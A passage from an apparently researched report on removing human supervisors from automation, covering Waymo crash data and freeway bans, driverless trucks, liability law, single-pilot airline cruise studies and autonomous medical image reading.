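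A developer therefore has to run cars without a driver before it can prove anything directly about deaths. Miles driven with an operator on board reflect the safety of both the operator and the software, and separating the two takes simulations like those of Schwall and colleagues. Waymo had driven only 65,000 driverless miles by September 2020, shortly before it opened its driverless service to the public. Waymo defends deploying first and gathering this evidence afterwards by citing a later RAND study, which modelled the deployment of cars only slightly safer than human drivers and found that it would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That argument is sound only if the early cars are at least slightly safer, and the direct evidence for this was thin in 2020 but is much stronger now.

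### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the five areas where it has driven most.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Over the whole distance, the top row amounts to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police records and estimates of miles driven by passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes. People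 don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure for crashes with any reported injury. It doesn't do this for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

The largest gains come where drivers commonly make mistakes. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A cautious car can't do much to stop the driver behind from hitting it. *Rise of the machines*, the research paper behind the IIHS article, found the same pattern. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often.

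Critics point out that Waymo's own staff wrote most of the research. IIHS offers the best check, because it used a different method. Its researchers read the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and kept the 22% (of 736) that were serious enough that a reasonable person would have called the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's own, and as the 80% reduction that Waymo researchers found earlier over the first 7.1 million miles, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports. The reduction has stayed at about 80% while mileage grew almost fortyfold, so it is unlikely to be luck.

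The choice of human benchmark matters more than the size of the sample. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that crashes per mile can be validly compared only if roads, places and conditions also match. Waymo's injury rate is slightly higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, at 0.67 per million miles against 0.56, yet it reports a larger improvement on human drivers in San Francisco, 90% against 71%, because it puts the human rate there at 6.71 and in Phoenix at 1.95. IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The two studies count different crashes over different years, so they don't contradict each other, but the size of Waymo's advantage in any one city is much less certain than its existence.

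The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Insurance claims allow a partial check on the effect of car age. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Some of its taxis are empty between rides, with nobody inside to hurt, but that can't account for much of the advantage. Airbags deploy even in empty cars, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

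Nobody can make this comparison for other companies, because companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive or whether a supervisor was on board, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Tesla's website claims that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026), but without the mileage a reader can't tell how impressive that is. IIHS says its own method of having people read every crash report can't keep up as fleets grow.

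### Failures that crash rates leave out

Waymo's figures cover city streets it knows well, in places without much snow. They exclude freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. Freeways have also given it the most trouble. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas until November 2026. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

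California had imposed an earlier restriction, and Waymo had made corrections after similar incidents in May. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* also lists a recall of nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June over closed ramps and construction zones, a pause in Texas and Georgia after cars entered flooded streets, and a recall in December 2025 after cars passed stopped school buses. Waymo suspended freeway driving across the country while it reviewed its performance, and its freeway tests in California continue with specialists behind the wheel. A staged release can therefore be reversed, as this one has been on freeways, where Waymo has returned to human supervision.

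The construction incidents that Waymo described caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not appear in its crash figures. The regulator still called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". A state official can hardly ignore cars that repeatedly drive towards road workers, whatever their average safety record. The three cars in one closure also illustrate a risk that human drivers don't pose. Every car in a fleet has the same software, so one flaw can cause the same mistake on many roads at once until the company fixes it.

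Emergency crews raise a similar objection. San Francisco's fire department complained in 2023 that driverless cars were getting in the way of its engines and firefighters. Waymo responds to worries about cars that stop in the road by saying that its data include any resulting collisions. That is true, but crash data do not show delays, such as an ambulance arriving two minutes late. Cities would have to record those separately.

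### The same cars under different laws

The federal government regulates how manufacturers build vehicles, and the states decide who may drive them. No federal rule requires a person in the driver's seat of a car, so the states have written their own rules. As a result, Waymo can run the same software with an empty driver's seat in Atlanta but not in Washington, D.C.

Texas has allowed driverless vehicles since 2017. In 2026 it began requiring companies to register with the state and draw up emergency plans with local police. Tesla had 42 autonomous vehicles registered there in May and more than 1,500 in November. Colorado's law, also passed in 2017, prevents cities from regulating the cars. Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars* reports that the state licensed Waymo's taxis as "luxury limousines" because it had no form for autonomous vehicles, and that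 Waymo certified its own safety by ticking a box. Denver can do little more than issue parking and traffic tickets, although Waymo's cars have driven into a farmers' market and onto wet asphalt. City police have also recorded four minor crashes involving Waymo, none of them the company's fault.

Washington, D.C., allows tests of self-driving cars only with a human driver behind the wheel, and Waymo has been running such tests for more than two years. A bill by councilmember Charles Allen would have allowed driverless taxis by 2028. To win over opponents, he limited each company to 200 vehicles and the whole city to 800, and added a right for Uber and Lyft drivers to bargain collectively. The bill failed in committee on 12 November 2026 on a 3–3 vote. Ibrahim's *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs* attributes the defeat mainly to fears of job losses. Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous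 vehicles to DC fails* reports opponents' other concerns, including motorcades and protests, and quotes mayor-elect Janeese Lewis George, who voted against the bill, as saying that the city "cannot be a guinea pig".

32BJ SEIU, whose lift operators struck in New York in 1945, was one of the unions that opposed the bill. Its vice-president Jaime Contreras said the union accepts the technology but wants protections for workers first. The lift operators could not stop owners from buying automatic lifts, but a driverless taxi company needs the city's permission, so one committee vote was enough to keep human operators in Waymo's cars.

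The contrast between states is useful because the machine is the same in each. If reliability alone decided when supervisors leave, Waymo would have removed them in Washington at about the same time as in other large cities. But the contrast is not a controlled experiment. Kara Kockelman, an engineer at the University of Texas, told Texas Public Radio that companies chose Texas for its permissive rules, and that mild weather may have played a part. Comparing crash rates in permissive and strict states would therefore be a poor way to tell whether the rules make people safer.

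A car without a steering wheel or pedals breaks federal safety standards written for human drivers, so its maker needs an exemption, and the law limits exemptions to 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer. Waymo's converted passenger cars keep their controls and don't need one. Zoox, a company owned by Amazon, builds a taxi with no controls, and in July 2026 it obtained the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). The cap therefore restricts the most fully automated design, in which a human supervisor would have no controls to take over. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised the limit to 100,000 in stages, but the Senate did not pass it, and supporters have since reintroduced it in new versions.

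The administration also began work in July on requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). *Autonomous trucks are hitting the road. Are the laws ready?*, in the truckers' magazine Land Line, notes that federal regulators have still set no clear national safety rules for such vehicles.

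### Aurora's observer

Aurora put driverless freight trucks on public roads in Texas in May 2025. Soon afterwards PACCAR, which built the trucks, asked for a person in the driver's seat, and Aurora agreed, although no regulator had required it. Aurora said the request did not reflect any safety or technical problem, and that the observer monitored the trip and could help if the truck broke down. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that observers could sit in any seat, because "they do not interact with the truck" while it drives itself.

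An observer who never intervenes has a catch rate of zero, so under the break-even rule the job can't pay for itself at any wage. PACCAR still had reason to want one because it would face lawsuits and bad publicity after a crash, while Aurora and its customers would receive most of the savings from an empty cab. The precaution also cost PACCAR little because Aurora paid for the observer. Lift owners had a similar motive for keeping operators in automatic lifts.

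In July 2026 Aurora launched a second generation of trucks with nobody in the front seats, using a different manufacturer's vehicle, the International LT. A member of its roadside assistance team sometimes rides in the back. FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware* reports that PACCAR and Volvo had not yet fully approved trucks without an observer. It also quotes a Morgan Stanley analyst who called the empty cab the "final significant milestone" before commercial use, since investors had kept asking why somebody was still on board.

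The evidence for trucks is far weaker than the evidence for taxis. Aurora's trucks had driven nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Even if no one had been injured in those miles, that would rule out only injury rates above about seven per million miles, which is higher than the human rate on the city streets where Waymo operates. A loaded truck at freeway speed can also do much more damage than a taxi, so removing its driver requires more proof. Aurora therefore relies mainly on its safety case, a structured argument that its trucks are safe. An outside firm, Edge Case, reviewed the argument and found it well structured, but only miles on the road can test whether it is right.

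Aurora expects to have 200 driverless trucks working by the end of 2026, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. One obstacle was a federal rule that requires truck drivers who stop on the shoulder to set out warning triangles. The rule in effect required a person on board, though that was not its purpose. In October 2026 the federal trucking regulator allowed driverless trucks to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small truckers, objected that the regulator was putting technology profits ahead of safety and truckers' livelihoods.

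The Teamsters, an American union that represents many truck drivers, have fought for a rule explicitly requiring a human on board. In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature passed union-backed bills that would have required a trained person in heavy autonomous trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. When the state adopted rules in 2026 that let companies test such trucks, the Teamsters sued to have them repealed. Days later the state gave the first permits to Aurora and its competitor Kodiak (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). By then the union had delayed driverless trucks in California but not stopped them, while opponents in Washington, D.C., had kept robotaxis out altogether.

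### Who answers for a car with no driver

After an ordinary crash, the injured person usually claims that a driver was careless, and the driver's insurer pays. When nobody is driving, the claim has to go to a company. In the United States, the victim may argue that the company ran its fleet carelessly or that the vehicle was defective, though state laws differ. Proving a defect can mean proving a flaw in software the victim has never seen. News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio lawmakers push to get ahead of driverless car regulations* describes an Ohio bill that would make owners responsible for a vehicle's traffic violations and require ride companies to carry $1 million of insurance. Mike Maillis, a lawyer who supports driverless cars, wants the bill to include strict liability, so that the owner or manufacturer would pay for injuries without the victim having to prove fault.

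A robotaxi company such as Waymo designs the software, owns the cars and runs the service, so no driver or separate fleet owner shares the blame. It is likely to bear more of the cost of its errors than firms in the Runaway Risk Zone of Catalini and colleagues' model, and this gives it a reason to stop driving on freeways when something goes wrong. Responsibility may be more divided for trucks. Aurora has so far owned and operated its trucks, but it expects to offer them for customers to own and operate in 2027. The developer, the truck maker and the haulier could then blame one another, and courts would have to divide the cost.

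In the opinion column *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) calls the industry that profits from crash injuries the biggest obstacle to safer cars. Lawyers have a financial interest in these laws, but the opponents who defeated the Washington bill cited jobs and readiness, and Maillis, who would gain from strict liability, wants the Ohio bill to pass.

Britain has settled more of the question in advance. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises vehicles to drive themselves, and a company is responsible for how each one drives. A person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives while the system is in control. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance, and must take over when the car properly prompts them to. When a journey has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator takes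 on duties of its own. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, a person hurt by an insured car that was driving itself is paid by the insurer without having to find the flaw in the software. The insurer can then recover the money from the manufacturer or whoever else was at fault.

The 2024 Act also requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, while American law mostly leaves the standard of comparison open. Waymo's main figures compare its cars with all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so even a 95% reduction does not directly show that the cars meet the British standard. In 2025 the government set a target of putting the full system into effect in the second half of 2027. Britain settled who would be responsible before allowing driverless cars at scale, whereas American companies have been running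 them for years under rules that vary by state.

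## Airline cockpits

An airliner's autopilot can fly most of a route, and many airliners can land themselves, yet every large passenger jet has two pilots in the cockpit. During the cruise they are on the loop, watching equipment that flies by itself. The European manufacturers Airbus and Dassault want permission for one pilot to sleep during the cruise while the other watches alone. Regulators have so far refused, more because the arrangement hasn't been proven safe than because of doubts about the autopilot.

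### From five people to two

Long-distance airliners of the late 1940s often carried five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Radio operators mostly disappeared during the 1950s, once clear voice radio let pilots talk to controllers themselves. Navigators followed in the 1960s and 1970s, as equipment that tracks an aircraft's position replaced them on ocean crossings. The flight engineer, who looked after the engines, fuel and electrical systems, lasted longest. In 1981 an American presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of jets without a flight engineer, and the Boeing 767 entered service with two-pilot crews in 1982.

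Each of those steps removed a specialist whose work a machine had taken over, and left two pilots. Removing one of them leaves nobody who can check the other's flying or take over if the other falls ill.

Pilots enter the route into a computer, and the autopilot follows it, holding height, speed and heading. In 1965 a British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers aboard, and many airliners now land themselves in fog at suitably equipped airports. Pilots still taxi and take off, and they decide what to do about storms, faults and sick passengers. Automatic taxiing and take-off were still at the research stage in 2025, according to *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), which describes the pilot of a modern Airbus A350 or Boeing 787 as a systems manager and decision-maker.

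### The equivalent-safety test

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights by any turbojet or any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will relax the rule for large aircraft only if the new arrangement offers an "equivalent level of safety", meaning it is at least as safe as flying with two pilots.

The test is hard to pass because flying with two pilots is already so safe. In a paper published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, 2022), European states said that the accident rate had long been falling and described commercial flying as the safest means of transport. Suppose that two-pilot jets have one fatal accident in every five million flights, a round figure for illustration. By the 3/p rule, airlines would need 15 million flights without a fatal accident to show that a new arrangement was no worse.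 A hundred aircraft, each making two long flights a day, would take about 205 years to complete that many. Most fatal accidents happen near the ground, so a lone pilot in the cruise would have to match an even lower rate.

The break-even rule can't settle the matter either. If we assume a second pilot costs $300 an hour and a crash costs $3 billion, the second pilot is worth the money if they prevent at least one crash in every 10 million flight hours. Nobody can directly measure an effect that small. Under the equivalent-safety test, this uncertainty counts against removing the pilot, because whoever wants to do so has the burden of proof.

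Small aircraft may fly with one pilot because a crash would kill far fewer people. Rutten and colleagues note that a large airliner can carry 10 to 100 times as many people. Some business jets, such as the Cessna Citation 525 and the HondaJet, are approved for a single pilot, and the HondaJet's approval depends on a working autopilot. The same approach would not meet the safety standard for airliners, because regulators accept a lower standard for small aircraft, including more frequent system failures.

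Airlines bear much of the cost of a crash themselves. On international flights, the Montreal Convention of 1999 makes an airline pay for a passenger's death or injury up to a fixed limit, even if it did nothing wrong. Above that limit, it must pay unless it can prove it was not negligent. An airline that saved money by weakening its crews therefore could not easily pass the cost of a resulting crash on to passengers.

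### What a sleeping pilot can't do

Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022, according to Travel Tomorrow. Their proposal for extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) would keep two pilots in the cockpit for take-off and landing. EASA hired the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre and several partners to assess it, with a budget of €930,000. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, June 2025) presents the main results.

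The researchers considered solo periods of 120 to 150 minutes. They reviewed earlier studies, interviewed people in the industry, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. In an A320 simulator they tested fatigue, boredom and grogginess after waking, and in an A350 simulator they tested how a lone pilot copes with faults and emergencies. They then worked through about two dozen situations, from a routine radio call to an engine fire, and asked what would need to replace the second pilot in each.

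Pilots are good at noticing when a colleague is unwell. In an earlier simulation that Rutten and colleagues cite, crew members took 90 seconds on average to notice that the other pilot was subtly incapacitated. No existing instrument detects every kind of incapacitation, and the researchers expect pilots to reject intrusive sensors, such as those that record brain activity. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but a pilot who collapsed just after a visit might go unnoticed for nearly that long.

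Sudden medical incapacitation happens less than once in a million flight hours. Milder impairment seems to be far more common. About 6,300 pilots answered the survey, and those who gave details reported noticing a subtly incapacitated colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. If that rate held for pilots flying alone, the pilot would be subtly incapacitated during about one in 200 solo periods of 150 minutes. The figure is rough because the survey did not define subtle incapacitation and the answers probably include pilots who were only exhausted. It also leaves out every case that the other pilot missed.

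Fatigue may be worst for the pilot who stays awake. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The pilots at the controls felt bored throughout, without a second pilot to talk to. Watching a system that seldom needs help is tiring, as it is for drivers of partly automated cars.

The sleeping pilot can't help immediately either. Earlier studies show that people can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, which is known as sleep inertia. The A350 experiment included a fixed recovery period before the woken pilot could join in, but most participants found it hard to follow, and several called it unrealistic in an emergency. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what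 had happened and put on a mask in that time.

A lone pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes. In one simulated medical emergency, the pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the choice only after the second pilot returned. The researchers found no technology or procedure that could replace this cross-checking for every task. They also noted that the pilot flying must stay strapped in for the whole solo period, while healthy pilots use the toilet slightly more often than once every two and a half hours.

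Some results were more favourable to the manufacturers. Lone pilots rated their workload during normal flight as comfortable or lower. Crews handled an engine fire as well after a solo period that ended early as in ordinary two-pilot flying. But the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment did not test the most dangerous moment. The researchers warn that few crews took part, and a small experiment can easily miss a rare but serious difference.

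Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", partly because they couldn't estimate how well the new aircraft's systems would work. Manufacturers told them that these systems would monitor pilots' alertness and help crews to brief each other, but didn't explain how. The conclusion therefore means that manufacturers have not publicly shown solo cruising to be equally safe, not that it is dangerous.

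### The manufacturers' case

Airlines would benefit mainly on long flights. Pilots may work only for a limited time, so an airline must add a third pilot when a flight would exceed the limit for two, and a fourth on the longest flights. Khaleej Times' *Flydubai Tel Aviv flight diversion* (2026) reports that airlines start to need extra pilots on flights longer than eight to ten hours, and quotes an analyst who calls them a major burden because pilots are expensive and hard to recruit. If two pilots could take turns sleeping, an airline might manage with two where it now needs three.

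But permission to sleep would not by itself let an airline drop the third pilot. Regulators would also have to raise the separate limit on working hours for crews who rest in this way. Rutten and colleagues found no sign that regulators planned to raise it, so they expected no economic benefit and gave no estimate of savings. Airlines and manufacturers would meanwhile have to pay for new systems, procedures and training. The researchers define the purpose of eMCO as extending the time that two pilots can fly, so their economic analysis leaves out its main intended benefit.

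Airbus also argues that the change would help pilots by letting them rest more during a flight. Existing rules already let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, followed by 20 minutes to recover. Solo cruising would extend this practice, but the resting pilot would leave the cockpit and be away for much longer. Longer breaks would give pilots more chance to sleep, but the researchers could not tell whether crews would be less tired overall. The A320 results suggest that some of the fatigue would shift to the pilot who keeps flying.

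The manufacturers' strongest argument concerns the aircraft itself. Aviacionaldia's *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023), a reprinted Reuters story, reports that an A350 adapted for solo cruising would have extra automatic protection against fire and engine failure, and that its autopilot would keep working in more situations. If an aircraft could keep itself safe for half an hour after the only pilot awake collapsed, slow detection and a groggy colleague would matter much less. Regulators could test this engineering claim if manufacturers published the details.

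### The pilots' unions

Unions have campaigned against solo cruising since 2023 under the slogan "Safety Starts with 2". The International Transport Workers' Federation joined them in December 2026, and its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* calls the plan "cost-cutting dressed up as progress". Pilots have an interest in protecting their jobs, but the study supports much of what they say about cross-checking, illness and fatigue.

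Some of the unions' claims go beyond the evidence. In *Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA, which represent pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers, told ICAO that the risks of solo cruising were beyond tolerable levels. The study did not measure the overall risk, and an unproven arrangement may still turn out to be safe. They also argue that eMCO would increase airlines' costs, which is likely only if limits on working hours stay as they are. The unions' answer to Airbus's argument about tired crews is more persuasive. A lawyer for the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest pilots' union, says that countries with exhausted pilots should improve their rest rules instead (quoted in Francis, *RCO Update*, 2025).

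ALPA also cites American records from the 1980s. In that decade, 32 pilots became incapacitated on single-pilot charter and other on-demand flights, and 32 people died. On scheduled airline flights with two pilots, there were 51 such cases, and the other pilot landed safely every time. These figures exaggerate the difference because they come from accident records, which would probably leave out a lone pilot who felt ill and still landed. The small single-pilot aircraft also lacked modern automatic landing systems, and under eMCO a second pilot would still be on board.

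Two recent emergencies show that a second pilot can be a safeguard or a danger. In June 2026 the captain of an Air Canada regional flight with 61 passengers had an apparent seizure, and the first officer landed alone in Boston, according to IBTimes UK's *'It Was Horrifying'*. In September a flydubai jet dropped more than 14,000 feet in under 30 seconds during a fight in the cockpit. The UAE's attorney general says the co-pilot attacked the captain with an axe, according to Khaleej Times' *Flydubai reserves further comment as probe into FZ1073 ‘terrorist act’ continues* (2026), and the investigation continues. Even so, a pilot who meant harm would be harder to stop if alone at the controls.

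Like the opponents of robotaxis in Washington, D.C., the pilots' unions can win by persuading the people who write the rules. Francis reports that 190 members of the US House of Representatives and 35 senators signed letters in favour of two pilots. At ICAO's 2022 assembly, supporters of eMCO submitted a paper asking the organisation to work towards international standards for it. Nobody submitted a paper in favour at the 2025 assembly. ALPA's president attributes this to the unions' preparation, but EASA's study, published only three months before the assembly, may have had as much effect.

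### What regulators will accept next

In February 2023, EASA was still considering letting one pilot fly alone during cruise as early as 2027, according to Reuters' *European regulator rules out single-pilot flying by 2030*. In January 2025, it postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). After a study, EASA said it would concentrate on a "smart cockpit", whose systems reduce workload and monitor pilots' alertness. Manufacturers must first show that these systems improve safety while two pilots are still flying.

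Such trials can't show how a lone pilot would cope, just as a robotaxi with a test driver can't show how it would do without one. But researchers could use them to compare how often, and how fast, the monitoring system and the other pilot notice that a pilot is impaired. This would take a small fraction of the time needed to compare crash rates. If pilots notice an impaired colleague twice in every 1,000 flight hours, a hundred aircraft each flying 5,000 hours a year would record about 1,000 cases in one year.

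American rules also require two pilots in large passenger and cargo aircraft. In June 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and EASA agreed to speed up the introduction of automated cockpit technology, according to AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026). The announcement did not mention smaller crews.

The FAA brought back the second pilot on some business jets in September 2026, when it stopped granting exemptions that let one pilot fly certain older Cessna Citations designed for two. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that these aircraft had accidents about twice as often as similar Citations approved for one pilot. The FAA also found incomplete training records and falsified checks. Both groups of aircraft were flying with one pilot, so the comparison doesn't show how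 much a second pilot helps. It suggests that flying with one pilot is less safe in a cockpit designed for two. The FAA's findings on training show that an exemption's conditions protect people only if someone enforces them.

Automation has gone furthest in small aircraft that are already allowed to fly with one pilot. Some have a system that chooses an airport and lands if the pilot can't, and a passenger can start it with a button. This gives a lone pilot's passengers a backup they didn't have before. In an airliner, the same system would have to replace a trained second pilot, which is a much higher standard. The technology can therefore spread through small aircraft for years without coming close to that standard.

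Industry officials told Reuters in 2023 that single-pilot flying might start with cargo, because passengers might refuse to fly with one pilot. A cargo crash would also kill fewer people on board, though it could still kill people on the ground. Reliable Robotics, an American company, flew a small Cessna cargo plane with nobody on board in 2023, but in 2025 Rutten and colleagues still described remote control of civil aircraft as research. One disadvantage of large cargo jets for solo cruising is that they carry no cabin crew to check that the pilot on duty is awake.

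## Reading medical images

In American clinics, software can read photographs of a diabetic patient's eyes and decide whether the patient needs to see a specialist, without a specialist checking the photographs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, authorised the first such system in 2018. On a chest scan, software may mark a suspicious spot, but a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images, reads the scan and signs the report. Radiologists still sign nearly every report, although the FDA had authorised 1,430 AI devices by the end of 2025, 1,094 of them for radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

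### Eye screening without a specialist

Diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes causes to the retina at the back of the eye, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. The IDx-DR system moves the test to the family doctor's office. A staff member takes four photographs, and the software checks within seconds whether they are clear enough, then reports whether it has detected more than mild retinopathy. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, and the others should have another test a year later.

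*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. At least one of the researchers worked for the system's maker. Staff with four hours' training ran it at ten primary care sites. Expert photographers also took more detailed images of the same eyes, which a specialist reading centre graded. The researchers could fully analyse 819 people, of whom 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The software flagged 173 of those 198 and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it flags) was 87.2%, against a target of 85%, and its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears) was 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%. Another 40 people had no grade from the reading centre. If the software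 had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

About one in 23 of the people whom the software cleared had disease that a specialist should have seen. Such errors are tolerable in primary care because most do limited harm. The software flagged everyone with the most advanced form of retinopathy, and earlier damage that it missed may be found at the next year's test. A false alarm leads to a visit to a specialist, who examines the eye before treating anything. The alternative to the software was also poor. In earlier studies, eye doctors who examined the retina directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases that needed a specialist, and many patients had no examination at all.

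The FDA's standard was much easier to test than the one European regulators apply to airliners. A trial with 198 diseased patients can show whether software finds about 85% of cases. If the FDA had demanded proof that the software missed fewer than one case in 1,000, the trial would have needed about 3,000 diseased patients without a miss, by the 3/p rule. At the trial's rate of disease, finding that many would have meant testing more than 12,000 people.

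The authorisation also restricts the software to certain conditions, much as a robotaxi's operational design domain does. Mousa explains in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that patients must be adults with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and that the software must stop and refer the patient to a specialist if glare or poor focus spoils the photographs. In the trial, it rejected the images of 33 of 852 people.

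Digital Diagnostics, which sells the system, carries product liability insurance and promises to reimburse a clinic for damages from a wrong reading if the clinic followed the FDA's conditions. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement innovative but exceptional. The arrangement removes a reason for family doctors to refuse the machine, since few would want to be liable for a retinal diagnosis they can't check. It also means that the company that can correct the errors pays for them.

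American clinics have been able to bill for the test since 2021, when medical billing added a code, 92229, for retinal screening that software reads by itself. Although permission, payment and insurance made unsupervised screening possible, use has remained low. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis of the years 2019 to 2023, in which fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had AI-based screening. The maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics use its system, and rivals have since appeared, including AEYE-DS, which Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues tested in more than 1,200 patients (*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, 2026). One likely obstacle is that a busy practice must still find the staff, the camera and the time. In the 2018 trial, about a third of patients needed more than one round of photographs,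 and nearly a quarter needed drops to widen their pupils.

### Why a radiologist still signs

The FDA offers two routes to authorisation for radiology software. If the software assists a physician, the company has to show that it performs as well as a product already on the market, and the terms of use require a licensed physician to read the scan and sign. To leave out the physician, the company must also prove that the software will reject any scan that is blurry, comes from an unusual scanner or is of a kind it can't reliably read. The agency asks for more because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. Of the 1,430 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 2025, 1,376 took the easier route, which keeps the radiologist.

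Most of these tools are also too narrow to work alone. The eye system tests for one thing, and a patient with a negative result needs nothing more from that test. But a chest scan may show a tumour, a broken rib or a collapsed lung, so software that finds only tumours can't establish that the scan is normal. Mousa reports that tools for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer make up about 60% of radiology models but cover only a minority of the imaging American hospitals do. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that did not supply the training data. Of the models in 2024 whose makers gave the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from a single hospital.

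Software is becoming less narrow, but it is not displacing the radiologist. In November 2026, a2z Radiology AI received European certification for a product that detects 182 kinds of finding on CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis, and drafts material for the report (a2z Radiology AI, 2026). The radiologist must still review the entire scan and remains responsible for the diagnosis. In the United States, two products that draft reports on chest X-rays have the FDA's breakthrough designation, which gives their makers more regular contact with the agency (Palmer, 2026). By June 2026, however, the FDA had authorised no product of this type.

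Broad software is harder to validate because a draft report can contain thousands of possible findings. The head of one of the companies told Palmer that testing each separately would be infeasible. Hospitals can use the software without such tests if a radiologist signs the report.

The signature also keeps the hospital insured. Diagnostic error accounts for roughly a third of American malpractice payouts, and radiologists are often sued. Mousa quotes standard contract language that covers only readings a licensed physician has reviewed, and reports that one insurer, Berkley, sells a policy with an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Insurers fear that one faulty program could injure many patients at once, the same danger a software flaw poses in a fleet of robotaxis. A hospital that dropped the signature would save part of a radiologist's time but might have to pay for a missed cancer itself.

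Payment rules also favour keeping a radiologist involved. An American hospital that wanted software to report scans alone would have to seek exceptions to the norms on billing and on who may practise medicine. From 2001 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid about $7 more for a screening mammogram if the radiologist used computer-aided detection, an early technology that marked suspicious areas. By 2010 radiologists used it on about 74% of American mammograms.

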